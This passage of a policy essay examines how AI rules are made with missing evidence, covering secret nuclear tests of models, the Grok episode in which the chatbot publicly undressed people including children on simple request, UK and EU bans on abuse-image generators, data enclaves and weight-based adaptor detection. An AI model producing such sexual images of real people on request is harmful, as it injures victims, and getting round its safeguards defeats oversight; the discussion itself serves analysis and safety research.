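A conclusion based on secret evidence can justify a short, reversible step, such as delaying a release for a month while a second group of experts with security clearance checks the result. It is a poor basis for a permanent law, because legislators would not know how strong the evidence was, whether it applied to newer models, or what finding should change their minds.

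### What secrecy costs

Secrecy hides mistakes as well as sensitive information. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to classified information owe much of their power to it and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz believed that a country would be militarily stronger if it were open in peacetime, even if its rivals were not. This is hard to believe about bomb designs but more plausible for tests of AI models, because the methods are new and outsiders often find problems. For example, researchers changed the explanation for the beginners' failures in the Active Site biology trial after they read the participants' chat transcripts. If the trial had been classified, the first explanation might have gone uncorrected for years.

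Secrecy also has limits, because foreign developers can release open-weight models whatever the Atomic Energy Act says, and people can work out designs without secret documents, as Morland and Phillips both did. Phillips concluded from his own design that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson ask similarly whether governments would do better to concentrate on the later steps towards a weapon than on the information, if anyone can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy alone, but it doesn't justify publishing the designs, because even a delay of a few years is worth having.

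Classification can also outlast the reason for it. Information that is born secret stays secret until an official releases it. An official could face serious trouble for releasing something dangerous, but few people will ever notice if a harmless document stays secret. FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reports that Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to let his department return weapons information to the Restricted Data category after having removed it. He thought that some design information lacked adequate protection, and he may have been right. The law, as published on GovInfo, now allows this when it is in the interest of national security.

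AI test results should lose their sensitivity much faster than bomb designs do. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024 and is many generations old, so the NNSA could probably now publish a short summary of how it did on the tests, without the questions, at almost no risk.

### Separating methods from conclusions

Much of the disagreement about secrecy becomes easier to settle when one looks at the parts of a test separately. For a nuclear test of an AI model, a reasonable division might look like this:

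| Part of the test | Would publishing it help an attacker? | Would it help the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and correct answers | Yes, a great deal | Little, since few people could judge them |
| Ways of getting past the safeguards | Yes, until the developer fixes them | Mainly other developers |
| Model, date, and number of questions and testers | Hardly | Yes, it shows how thorough the test was |
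| Whether the model gave meaningful help | Sometimes | Yes |
| Whether the developer then fixed the problem | Hardly | Yes |

The fourth row is the difficult one, because a conclusion can also be an attention hazard. If the government announced that a certain model gave good advice on nuclear weapons, it would be telling attackers which model to use. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the government can wait until the developer fixes it and then publish. Waiting may not help with an open-weight model, because people will still have copies of the unfixed version.

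The government could publish a yearly total, such as "we tested twelve models and asked for changes to three". This would show legislators how common the problem was without telling attackers which models to try. Announcing every model that passed would not keep the others secret, because attackers would soon learn to look for the ones the government never mentioned.

An independent reviewer can also read the secret parts. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In a later review, on the risk that AI will automate research and development, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions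 depend on evidence the public cannot see. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know where, and they no longer depend only on the company's word. The same method would suit Anthropic's redacted biological results.

For nuclear tests, the reviewer would need security clearance and should not belong to the agency that ran the test. An allied government could review some secret tests, but the White House seems to want more control over foreign testing. In September 2026 it sought a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Companies also don't always use the checks available to them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports. It had not asked for one when the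 August 2026 report appeared with an incident redacted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

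## How are rules made when the evidence is missing?

Without test results, legislators and companies rely mostly on comparisons with older harms, counts of reports, expert judgement and scandals. The judges in the Anderegg case, for example, applied rulings from 1969 and 2002 to images from a modern AI model, and Anthropic asks panels of experts whether its models could help someone develop a new biological weapon. Such evidence is often enough to show that a danger is real, but it is much less useful for judging how large the danger is or which safeguards work. As a result, recent laws are clearer about what they forbid than about how a developer can show compliance.

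### The Grok episode

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. They only had to reply to someone's picture with a request, and Grok would publicly post the altered version in the same thread. The victims included celebrities, private citizens and children. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites analyses that put the peak at more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That figure combines images of adults and children, so it doesn't show how much child sexual abuse imagery Grok made.

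Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, at first seemed to treat the trend as a joke. According to Techdirt, he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". X's leadership dismissed the reports as "legacy media lies". As more journalists pointed out that Grok was doing this to children too, Musk announced that people who misused it would "suffer consequences". X eventually restricted image generation for some users and said it had made fixes.

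Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. India demanded an audit and threatened to remove X's legal immunity for users' posts. The European Union opened formal proceedings under its Digital Services Act, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began an investigation. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, but Lau and colleagues found that no US regulatory agency had officially responded by the start of February. Establishing what went wrong takes much longer, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

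The lawsuits are partly about who is responsible. In January, women whom users had digitally undressed brought a class action accusing xAI of negligently releasing a product that exploits women for profit. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge has refused to pause a claim of this kind or move it to Texas. In the separate suit against xAI and Stability AI that Huo described, one plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. She alleges that xAI sent NCMEC only the original photograph and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images. The plaintiffs also say Stability AI released an early version of Stable Diffusion without adequate safeguards and later weakened stronger safeguards after users complained, as SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against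 X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports.

In July xAI sued one of its users, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, called it the first such case. The company argues that under its terms of service the man should pay if his victims sue xAI. xAI also said that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. In April it told Senator Grassley about more than 127,000 reports for the same year, so the two totals presumably cover different things.

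Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. The company replied that people who tried to make abuse imagery with Grok had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That may be true of the most explicit images, but in January users were undressing people in images with a simple reply.

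The law on abuse imagery only partly explains this failure. xAI could lawfully have asked Grok to undress consenting adult employees in photographs. If Grok had done so, the company would have had a clear warning before the public did. It is not known whether xAI ran such a test. Kale and colleagues found no public safety document for some products, including xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine.

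Scandals are also an unrepresentative sample of harms. Grok's images appeared in public, underneath the victims' photographs. The leading "nudification" sites, which undress people in uploaded pictures, drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). None of these sites has caused an international crisis like Grok's, probably because their users mostly keep the results to themselves or share them privately. Legislators who respond mainly to scandals will focus most on products that cause harm in public.

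One advantage of lawsuits as a source of evidence is that courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. In another proposed class action, a survivor alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it has generated (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). No outsider could check this by using Grok, but the company's records might show whether it is true. The public may still never see those records if the parties settle privately.

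### Britain's ban on image generators

It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or share AI-made abuse images, but not to own a model that someone had adapted to make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, so a file that adapts a model would count. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the thing.

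The Act protects people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it unreasonably long, and people who had one but no reason to suspect what it was. It also has defences for the police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, and a separate power to authorise testers. Internet companies are also protected if they unknowingly host a generator and remove it promptly once they learn of it. In late August 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

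The government's evidence is in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), which describes offenders who train models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and then sell the models. The Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. This is good evidence that these models exist and harm identifiable people.

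The rest of the evidence is less relevant. The factsheet's main statistics are that the foundation assessed more than 15,000 AI-made images and videos in two years, and that the number of videos rose steeply in 2025. These counts don't separate material made with specially adapted models, which the Act bans, from material made with ordinary models, which it doesn't. The factsheet uses the same statistics to support a different measure, on written manuals for abusers, although they don't count manuals. It also states that AI imagery "serves to normalise" child abuse, which nobody has measured.

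Much of the remaining justification for the Act came from comparison with older harms. The Act borrows its definition of an abuse image from laws of 1978 and 2009, and treats a realistic AI picture as a "pseudo-photograph", a category that existed before generative AI. This seems reasonable, because a convincing fake picture of a real child can harm that child however it was made.

The offence is probably justified even on this evidence. A model adapted to make abuse imagery has almost no legitimate use, so the public loses very little if it is banned. More evidence would help decide what else to do. For example, if most offenders use ordinary models, the ban will miss them, and the government says the ban is not aimed at AI developers.

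### The EU's test for providers

The EU has gone further and made developers responsible for ordinary models too. Its new ban covers AI systems that generate abuse imagery or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Simões (2026), in *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*, linked the ban to the Grok controversy. The timing is consistent with that link, since the European Parliament approved the ban in June, about five months after the scandal, as part of a law intended mainly to simplify the EU's AI Act (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the ban applies only from 2 December 2026. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

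The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not ban every system that could produce such material. To decide whether a provider may offer a system, a regulator would in effect work through three questions:

1. Did the provider intend the system to generate the material? If so, the system is illegal whatever safeguards it has.
2. If not, is the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works, without "significant technical modification"? If it isn't, the provider may offer the system.
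3. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably, and to correct misuse that people observe or report? If so, the provider may still offer it.

After the Grok episode, few companies that sell a general image generator could call abuse imagery unforeseeable. The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear, because the ban does not set a rate. If a system produced an illegal image once in every 10,000 attempts, an ordinary user would almost never see one, but someone who automated 10,000 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. It is also unclear whether adding an adaptor is a significant modification, since training one takes some skill but installing someone else's takes very little.

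Companies must then show that their safeguards are adequate. Under the regulation's introductory text, safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of illegal output. The obvious way to demonstrate a reduction is to measure how often the system produces abuse imagery with and without the safeguards. The EU allows such tests only where national law does, so providers elsewhere have to rely on less direct evidence.

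| Evidence a provider can collect | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Records of how it cleaned the training data | That it removed known illegal files | Whether the model can still combine lawful concepts |
| Proxy tests, for example with consenting adults | How well the safeguards stop similar requests | Whether they work as well for abuse imagery |
| Logs of blocked requests | How many attempts the filters caught | How many they missed |
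| Complaints and police reports | Some of the failures after release | Failures that nobody reported |

A regulator could reasonably accept a combination of these. Food inspectors check the temperature of a restaurant's refrigerator without waiting for customers to fall ill. But they can rely on that check because scientists know how temperature affects bacteria, and nobody has established how much each safeguard reduces abuse imagery. Until someone does, "state of the art" may come to mean whatever most companies do, and a company could comply with the law while using safeguards that barely work.

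The European Commission's guidelines may settle some of this. The Commission published a draft on the day the ban took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before they can read a final version.

The ban is much easier to apply to sites that advertise their ability to undress people, because their purpose is obvious without testing. But NewsIreland.EU reported that nine of the ten most popular such sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The Austrian politician Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Regulators had had less than a day to act, so the report shows only that most of these sites did not comply voluntarily.

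### Why weapons get more attention

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or delay a release. The frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Companies usually deal with abuse imagery in their ordinary usage policies.

US state laws show a similar division. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone create a biological or nuclear weapon. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Abuse imagery could harm thousands of children without meeting this definition, because it harms them in separate incidents. State laws punish people who make or possess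 abuse imagery but include little about how a developer should test a model. Oregon sued over Grok under a general consumer law, the Unlawful Trade Practices Act, and accused the company of misrepresenting Grok's safety features.

Developers set thresholds for biological weapons but not for abuse imagery, even though the evidence of actual harm is much stronger for abuse imagery. The size of the worst case explains this difference better than the evidence does. An epidemic could kill millions of people, so it makes sense to prepare for one even if it is unlikely. But this is a reason to worry about weapons, and it doesn't justify having no thresholds for abuse imagery.

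Some of the difference has more ordinary causes. The frameworks developed around language models, which mostly produce text, and criminal law covered abuse imagery long before the frameworks existed.

Taboo may also influence which dangers a framework covers. In a framework, the developer promises to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability, so it needs tests to detect that level. Developers can lawfully run such tests for biology, but an American developer that set a threshold for abuse imagery would have no lawful way to test whether its model had crossed it. Companies may therefore have written thresholds for the dangers they could measure. This is difficult to prove because they rarely explain why they left a subject out.

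### What a test is worth

An example shows how much a regulator loses without a test. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and completely prevents a loss of 100. Without the safeguard, the chance of that loss is either 2% or 30%, and the regulator thinks the two chances are equally likely.

| Policy | Expected cost if the chance is 2% | Expected cost if the chance is 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never require the safeguard | 2 | 30 | 16 |
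| Always require it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test first, and require it only if the chance is 30% | 2 | 10 | 6 |

A regulator who has to decide without evidence should require the safeguard, because its cost of 10 is less than the average cost of 16 without it. A perfect test would lower the average cost to 6, so the regulator should pay at most 4 for the test. The saving comes entirely from cases where the test shows that the danger is small and the regulator can skip the safeguard.

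Missing evidence makes the rules too strict in this example, but it can also make them too lax. If the safeguard cost 20, a regulator without the evidence would reject it and accept an expected loss of 16, even though the safeguard would be worth its cost if the chance were 30%. A perfect test would then be worth 5. So we can't tell in general whether a taboo leads to too much regulation or too little.

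Real tests are imperfect, especially proxy tests. Suppose that, in the original example, a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the result is reassuring, there is still a 20% chance that the danger is high, and the expected loss without the safeguard is 7.6, which is low enough that the regulator would not require it. The average cost across both results is 8.8, so the test is worth only 1.2. If the test were right less than about 71% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the regulator would require the safeguard whatever the result. Anyone who offers a proxy test as evidence should therefore have some idea of how often it is wrong.

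### When to act without evidence

Precaution is clearly right when the safeguard is so cheap that no plausible test result would change the decision. If the safeguard in the example cost 1, it would be worth having even at a 2% chance of loss, and testing first would waste money. Britain's ban on image generators is close to this case.

The case for precaution is also strong if a mistake would be permanent. Published model weights can't be recalled, so a company that wants to release an open-weight model should need better evidence of safety than one that keeps its model on its own servers. Legislators also shouldn't wait for evidence that would be too harmful to collect, such as the result of an experiment on whether synthetic imagery leads to child abuse.

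An expensive precaution is harder to justify if nobody can later show that it is unnecessary. Anthropic applies strict protections when it cannot rule out that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Such a rule gives a developer a reason to test, because a result showing low risk could spare it the cost of the protections. Where testing for abuse imagery is illegal, the developer doesn't have this incentive because it cannot lawfully get the result. It would have to keep paying for the safeguard even if the risk were tiny.

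Legislators can reduce this problem by treating early rules as provisional and collecting evidence while those rules are in force, much as Anthropic loosened its biology filters after release. The EU must keep its list of banned AI practices under review, but the reviewers will have little evidence unless the authorities record how many systems they examined and how often the safeguards failed.

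## Can researchers study data they may not see?

Police forces hold large collections of abuse imagery that could be used to test how well detection software works, but hardly anyone else is allowed to look at them. In Australia, a university team has helped train software on such images without seeing them. The method works, but it depends on police staff who check everything by hand, and a planned version for many organisations does not seem to have appeared. The method also does not make it legal to test what an image generator produces.

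### How statisticians share confidential records

Official statisticians have long dealt with a milder form of this problem. Economists can learn a lot from records about individual people and firms, but those records are confidential. In 2003 the board of Britain's Office for National Statistics considered a proposal for a data enclave, a controlled system where researchers run analyses on data they cannot copy and sometimes cannot see. It came with four tests of whether a use of the data was safe. Statisticians later added a fifth, about the data itself, and the tests became known as the Five Safes. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes how a system for analysing British health records uses them.

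| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? |
| Safe people | Will these researchers use the data properly? |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent unauthorised use and mistakes? |
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the data? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? |

For the last test, a member of staff usually reads the results before they leave the enclave. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a table of patients at a small-town hospital, by age and reason for admission. The table shows only one patient over 90, admitted for alcohol poisoning. Anyone who knows that a 93-year-old neighbour was in that hospital could learn the reason from the table. The checker might ask the researcher to merge the two oldest age groups. Deleting the single figure would not be enough if the table still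 gave the totals, because a reader could find it by subtraction. Checking takes time and skill. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), which describes software that does part of it, cites staffing as a barrier to wider use of enclaves.

*Using the Five Safes* explains that the people who run an enclave have to consider all five answers together. If a statistics office lets anyone download a file, it can't control who uses the file or where, so it has to remove almost everything that could identify someone. It can leave in more detail if only trained researchers use the file on a secure system.

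Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation calls the framework "a huge success story" in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*. But Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue in *Not fit for Purpose* that it gives little confidence that agencies follow the best safety practice or share data in the public interest. The five questions seem useful, but a good answer can go out of date. Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022) point out in *The Data Airlock* that after an agency approves researchers, their motives may change or criminals may break into their computers.

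### Why anonymising and encryption are not enough

Abuse imagery can never pass the "safe data" test. Statisticians protect people by removing names, merging categories or adding small random errors to numbers, but these methods work poorly on photographs. Australian law restricts any material that depicts or describes child sexual abuse, so a picture with a blurred face would presumably still be illegal. A picture edited enough to be legal would probably no longer contain what detection software needs to learn.

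An ordinary enclave doesn't solve the problem, because its users can usually see the data on their screens. Encryption protects stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before using them. One exception is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. Rolan and colleagues found it promising but far too slow for their purpose and limited in the calculations it allowed. Researchers had mostly used it to run already trained models on simple data, and seldom to train new ones.

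The team also considered processors that isolate a program from the rest of the computer. These can make this kind of work ten or more times slower. They protect a program and its data from outsiders, but don't stop the program itself from copying the data. Both technologies have probably improved since 2022, but someone would still have to check what each program does with the images.

### Inside the Data Airlock

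The Australian Federal Police and Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, built the Data Airlock, which Monash University in Melbourne hosts. Its first purpose was to help the police develop classifiers, programs that recognise abuse imagery and sort it into categories. CSIRO describes the approach as taking the model to the data.

The system has three parts, which Rolan and colleagues call zones. The public zone is a website. The secure zone is a powerful computer that trains and tests models. The restricted zone holds the images in encrypted storage, and police staff have to go there in person to load them. A job passes through the system like this:

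1. A researcher writes a program in Python, a common programming language, and uploads it to the website.
2. A data scientist from the police reads the program and looks for anything that could carry images out, deliberately or by accident.
3. If the program looks safe, the data scientist signs it digitally on a separate computer. The signature lets the system detect any later change to the program.
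4. The secure computer checks the signature and opens an isolated, temporary workspace, the "airlock" itself. The program gets one-time access to the images.
5. The program runs. The researcher cannot watch or interrupt it.
6. The system disconnects the images, and police staff check the results for any trace of them.
7. The researcher receives the approved results, which can include reports, graphs and the trained model, or learns that the program failed the first check.

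The sixth step is harder than the second. A person can read a short program, but a trained model may contain millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them what they reveal. Rolan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model. The first version of the Airlock did not guard against this. The classifiers were only for police use, and the police trusted the researchers not to pass them on. That was reasonable for one small team, but it would be risky with dozens of teams.

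### What the first version achieved

Rolan and colleagues judged the Airlock a success because university researchers developed and improved classifiers without having to look at the images. Their paper reports neither the classifiers' accuracy nor the number of programs the system ran. It is good evidence that the method is workable, but readers can learn little from it about how good the classifiers were.

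The project also left a lot of work to the police, who had to put the images into a usable form before any outsider could start. The labels describing each image's contents for the software came from earlier criminal investigations, so nobody had to view the material again just to label it.

A researcher who can't see an image can't notice that its label is wrong. If an investigator had labelled a harmless holiday photograph as abuse, the researcher might see only a slightly worse error rate and blame the software. Rolan and colleagues wanted a formal way for researchers to report odd results to people who could open the file. They concluded that police experts had to stay involved throughout.

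More users would have made other problems worse. The computer ran only one program at a time, and people did all the checking. Rolan and colleagues suggested that software might set aside the standard code so that police staff could concentrate on the unusual parts.

### The planned second version

The second version was meant to be federated, meaning that several organisations would each keep their own data and let approved programs run on it. A police force would publish a list of tasks it had already checked. Researchers could combine these tasks and run them on several forces' collections without moving any images across a border.

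This would improve the research as well as widen access. In *The perpetual twilight of records*, Rolan and Lewis (2024) warn that seized collections may not cover all ages, ethnic groups and regions. A classifier trained on one country's cases might therefore miss children from elsewhere.

The project's early publicity was ambitious. In 2019 Monash University's *Over-exposed* promised a system that would let researchers "globally" develop and test algorithms. *Towards a responsible innovation*, a report by Interpol and the UN crime research institute UNICRI, also predicted that outside groups would train and test software on seized data. In March 2022 Rolan and colleagues wrote that work on the second version was under way.

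More than four years later, there seems to be no public account of a finished federated version, of any outside group that has used the Airlock, or of research results from it beyond the 2022 paper, although the system was meant to open up a closed field. CSIRO says the project has attracted attention from a range of government agencies, which doesn't show that any of them have used it. The police may be running the system without publicising it, since they have good reasons not to describe their detection tools in detail.

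AiLECS, the laboratory behind it, has since announced other work, including a project described by the Australian Federal Police that subtly alters pictures to make them harder to misuse with AI. Rolan and Lewis have an unusually close relationship with the police, but they wrote in 2024 that research on real abuse imagery was problematic, partly because the police in Australia and many other places cannot share it. They preferred to begin with harmless substitutes, although they thought the police would still need real material to test the finished tools.

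Federated systems are hard to build even for less sensitive data. In Australian health research, ARDC's *Frontier Federated Machine Learning Capacity Building for Australia* calls the technique "still an emerging area". The EU is further along with planning. In June 2026, TEHDAS2's *Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* set out requirements for health data enclaves, including federated ones. Police forces would also have to deal with different national definitions of abuse imagery, since a file that one force labels illegal might be lawful in another country.

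### Supervised access

Researchers can also ask an organisation that is legally allowed to view the images to check them, as the Stanford team did with LAION-5B. American hotlines can give vetted partners limited access.

In rare cases, outsiders may view child sexual abuse material. *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ballin, Humphries and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how police, courts, companies and researchers use it. The review found that most outside use is "hands off" and "eyes off", meaning that the files stay with the police and outsiders don't view them. One exception was a researcher from ECPAT, a network of groups that oppose the sexual exploitation of children. For a joint study, Interpol gave this researcher supervised access to images of unidentified victims in its international database. Australian researchers have also analysed written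 records of grooming and of attempts to buy abuse material.

Supervised access suits questions that need human judgement, such as how abuse imagery is changing. A researcher who sees the images can notice something unexpected, which a researcher using the Airlock cannot. But few people can have this access, and it exposes them to the images. It can also slow software development, as Thorn's engineers found.

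### Donated childhood photographs

My Pictures Matter, another AiLECS project, avoids illegal images. It asks adults to donate ordinary photographs of themselves as children. The researchers want to use these photographs to train software that recognises children, and consensual adult pornography to train software that recognises sexual content. A file that contains both children and sexual content would probably be abuse imagery.

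Many existing collections of children's pictures were taken from the internet without the children's consent. My Pictures Matter accepts childhood photographs only from people who are now over 18 and can consent for themselves. They give an email address but no name, and they can withdraw a picture later. Monash University owns the collection, and police may not use it in operations.

When the project began in June 2022, Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* gave a target of at least 100,000 images by the end of that year. In September 2023, the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse* appealed for more images and reported that the project had fewer than 1,000. The first phase needed 10,000, and the full target was still about 100,000. At the rate of collection up to then, reaching the full target would take more than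 120 years. There seems to be no later public count.

Rolan and Lewis give several reasons why collecting photographs was difficult. Many people are understandably wary of giving them to a laboratory that works with the police. Campaigns spread quickly online when people share them without much thought, but informed consent requires people to stop and read. Some contributors sent innocent family pictures that showed nudity, and the team had to delete them. Several survivors of abuse asked whether they could contribute photographs from the years when they were being abused. The team welcomed these and took the questions as a sign of trust.

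Even 100,000 photographs would have limits. Some social groups may be overrepresented among the volunteers, and older people's childhood pictures look different from those taken on a modern phone. Software that detects children also makes many mistakes, as tests by Creţu and colleagues showed.

Even research with harmless pictures can raise ethical problems. Creţu and colleagues used images of celebrities' children in part of their work and later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead. They also kept their hand-labelled test pictures private, because people who wanted to collect children's images could have used them to check their own software. This precaution was sensible, but it makes the test harder for other researchers to repeat.

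### What survivors think

An enclave can limit who sees an image, but the person in it may object to any use at all. Monash University's *Handle with care* (September 2025) reports on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals, and on 87 anonymous survey responses. In a joint statement, the participants wrote that even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". Researchers at AiLECS led the study, so they were asking about practices their own laboratory had helped develop.

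Some survivors wanted institutions to keep them informed about such uses, and others did not. Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer who said several clients would have welcomed police use of their images to catch abusers, and that being consulted would have given them a sense of control. But many survivors are anxious because they don't know who has seen their images. For them, a system in which no researcher looks at the images may be better than supervised access, even if they would rather the police deleted everything.

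The study is too small to show what most survivors prefer, and people who volunteer for interviews may have stronger views than others. Still, the study makes a good case for asking survivors what they want. One of its 24 recommendations is a scheme that would notify survivors who choose to join. The police could also let survivors refuse research use. Hash matching would make it fairly easy to find known copies of a person's images and remove them.

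Many victims cannot be asked for consent because the police have not identified them. Others may not know that any images exist. Ballin and colleagues cite Ost and Gillespie, who concluded from a theoretical analysis that telling such people as adults would probably do more harm than good, but who wanted more research with survivors. If researchers could use only images whose subjects had consented, they would have to leave out unidentified children, whom the police most need to find.

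### Harm to staff

Abuse imagery also harms the people whose job is to look at it. Donnellan (2019), in *AFP using AI innovation to protect investigators from abhorrent material*, reports that this work often leads to higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among police officers. CSIRO says a single investigation can produce more than 100,000 labelled images or videos. Police forces offer investigators formal support, though Ballin and colleagues found its effectiveness debatable. Content moderators at online platforms may get very little support.

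The Airlock protects university researchers from this, but the police still have to label new images and investigate anything strange in the data. Its larger benefit would come later, if a good classifier let investigators view fewer files. Somebody should measure whether that happens, because if the police seized more devices and searched them faster, each investigator might see as much as before.

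### Who chooses the questions?

Police staff decide which images enter the Airlock, which programs run and which results come out. They also have a large influence on the laboratory. According to Monash University's *Monash and AFP launch AI research centre for safer communities*, the police expanded the laboratory with four years of funding from confiscated assets, and one of its two directors, Janis Dalins, is a police officer. Dalins also co-wrote the Airlock paper.

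This arrangement works well for building police tools. It would be less suitable for studying how often those tools flag innocent family photographs, or whether officers label images consistently. Nothing suggests that the police have blocked such a study, but a researcher who depends on them for data might not propose one, a chilling effect that could occur even if everyone involved meant well.

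The power to prevent leaks need not include the power to choose topics, though the police could fairly reply that somebody has to guard the images and that owners of official statistics also approve research on their data. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, discuss whether a project's purpose should be judged separately from the other four tests. For abuse imagery, an independent committee could approve projects and publish its reasons for any refusal, while the police checked only for leaks.

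Results are also hard to check independently. A researcher can publish the program but not the images, so a critic would need police permission to run it again. Even then, the collection might have changed because the police had added new cases or a survivor had withdrawn permission. My Pictures Matter has a similar problem whenever someone withdraws a photograph. Researchers could record which files they used, but they could not promise to keep the files forever.

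Commercial detection tools are often even harder to assess. Ballin and colleagues note that policymakers often rely on companies' figures for how well their tools work, most of which nobody has independently verified. Rolan and colleagues suggest that a later version of the Airlock could compare companies' models on a standard set of images without revealing how the models work. If the police published the scores, buyers and legislators would have an independent comparison for the first time, though they could not inspect the images. This may be the most useful thing an enclave could do for AI safety, and it would not require dozens of research teams.

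### Testing a generator

Enclaves work with existing images, so they can't answer some of the most important questions about image generators. For example, with police permission, researchers might be able to use a system like the Airlock to train the two models needed to measure the effect of the illegal pictures in LAION-5B, but comparing the models would still require prompting both to generate abuse imagery. Permission to hold illegal images does not automatically include permission to make new ones. A sealed workspace would not solve this problem, because the computer would still create the images even if nobody looked at them.

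A developer could use an enclave to test the filter that screens a generator's output, if the police had enough AI-made images in their collection. The test would show what share of those images the filter missed, but not how often the generator produces new ones.

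## Can a model be tested without producing illegal output?

Researchers can test a model to some extent without producing illegal output. They can examine, without generating a picture, an adaptor (a small file that specialises an image model) and judge whether its maker trained it on abuse imagery. In its first published test, one such method identified all 126 abuse adaptors. On a busy website it would also flag many adaptors that were not trained on such imagery, and it cannot yet show what an unadapted model can produce.

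The method comes from a team at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, the child-safety nonprofit. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, April 2026) uses its title as the name for the general problem of judging what a model has learned by examining its parameters or internal calculations, never its output. Unlike a proxy test, this approach lets researchers study the adaptors that matter. An earlier method also avoided generating images, but it needed a few example pictures of the forbidden content, so nobody could lawfully use it for abuse imagery.

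Websites that host adaptors often know little about how people made them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 image adaptors on one large platform and found that only 21% came with detailed records of their training.

### How Gaussian probing works

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise, like the static on an old television, and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The user's text guides each step. Along the way, the model calculates many intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, at every step, and earlier research suggests that some of them reflect the subject of the picture.

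An adaptor changes these numbers. Suriyakumar's team measures the change with a method it calls Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution that the noise follows:

1. The tester loads the adaptor into the image model it was made for.
2. A computer gives the model random noise, with no text request.
3. The model removes noise over 30 steps, and the computer records hidden activations at each step.
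4. The process ends before the model converts the result into a picture.
5. The computer repeats this with fresh noise, up to 1,024 times, and averages all the recordings.
6. A simple classifier uses the average to sort the adaptor into one of three classes: ordinary content, adult sexual content or abuse imagery.

In its simplest form, the average is:

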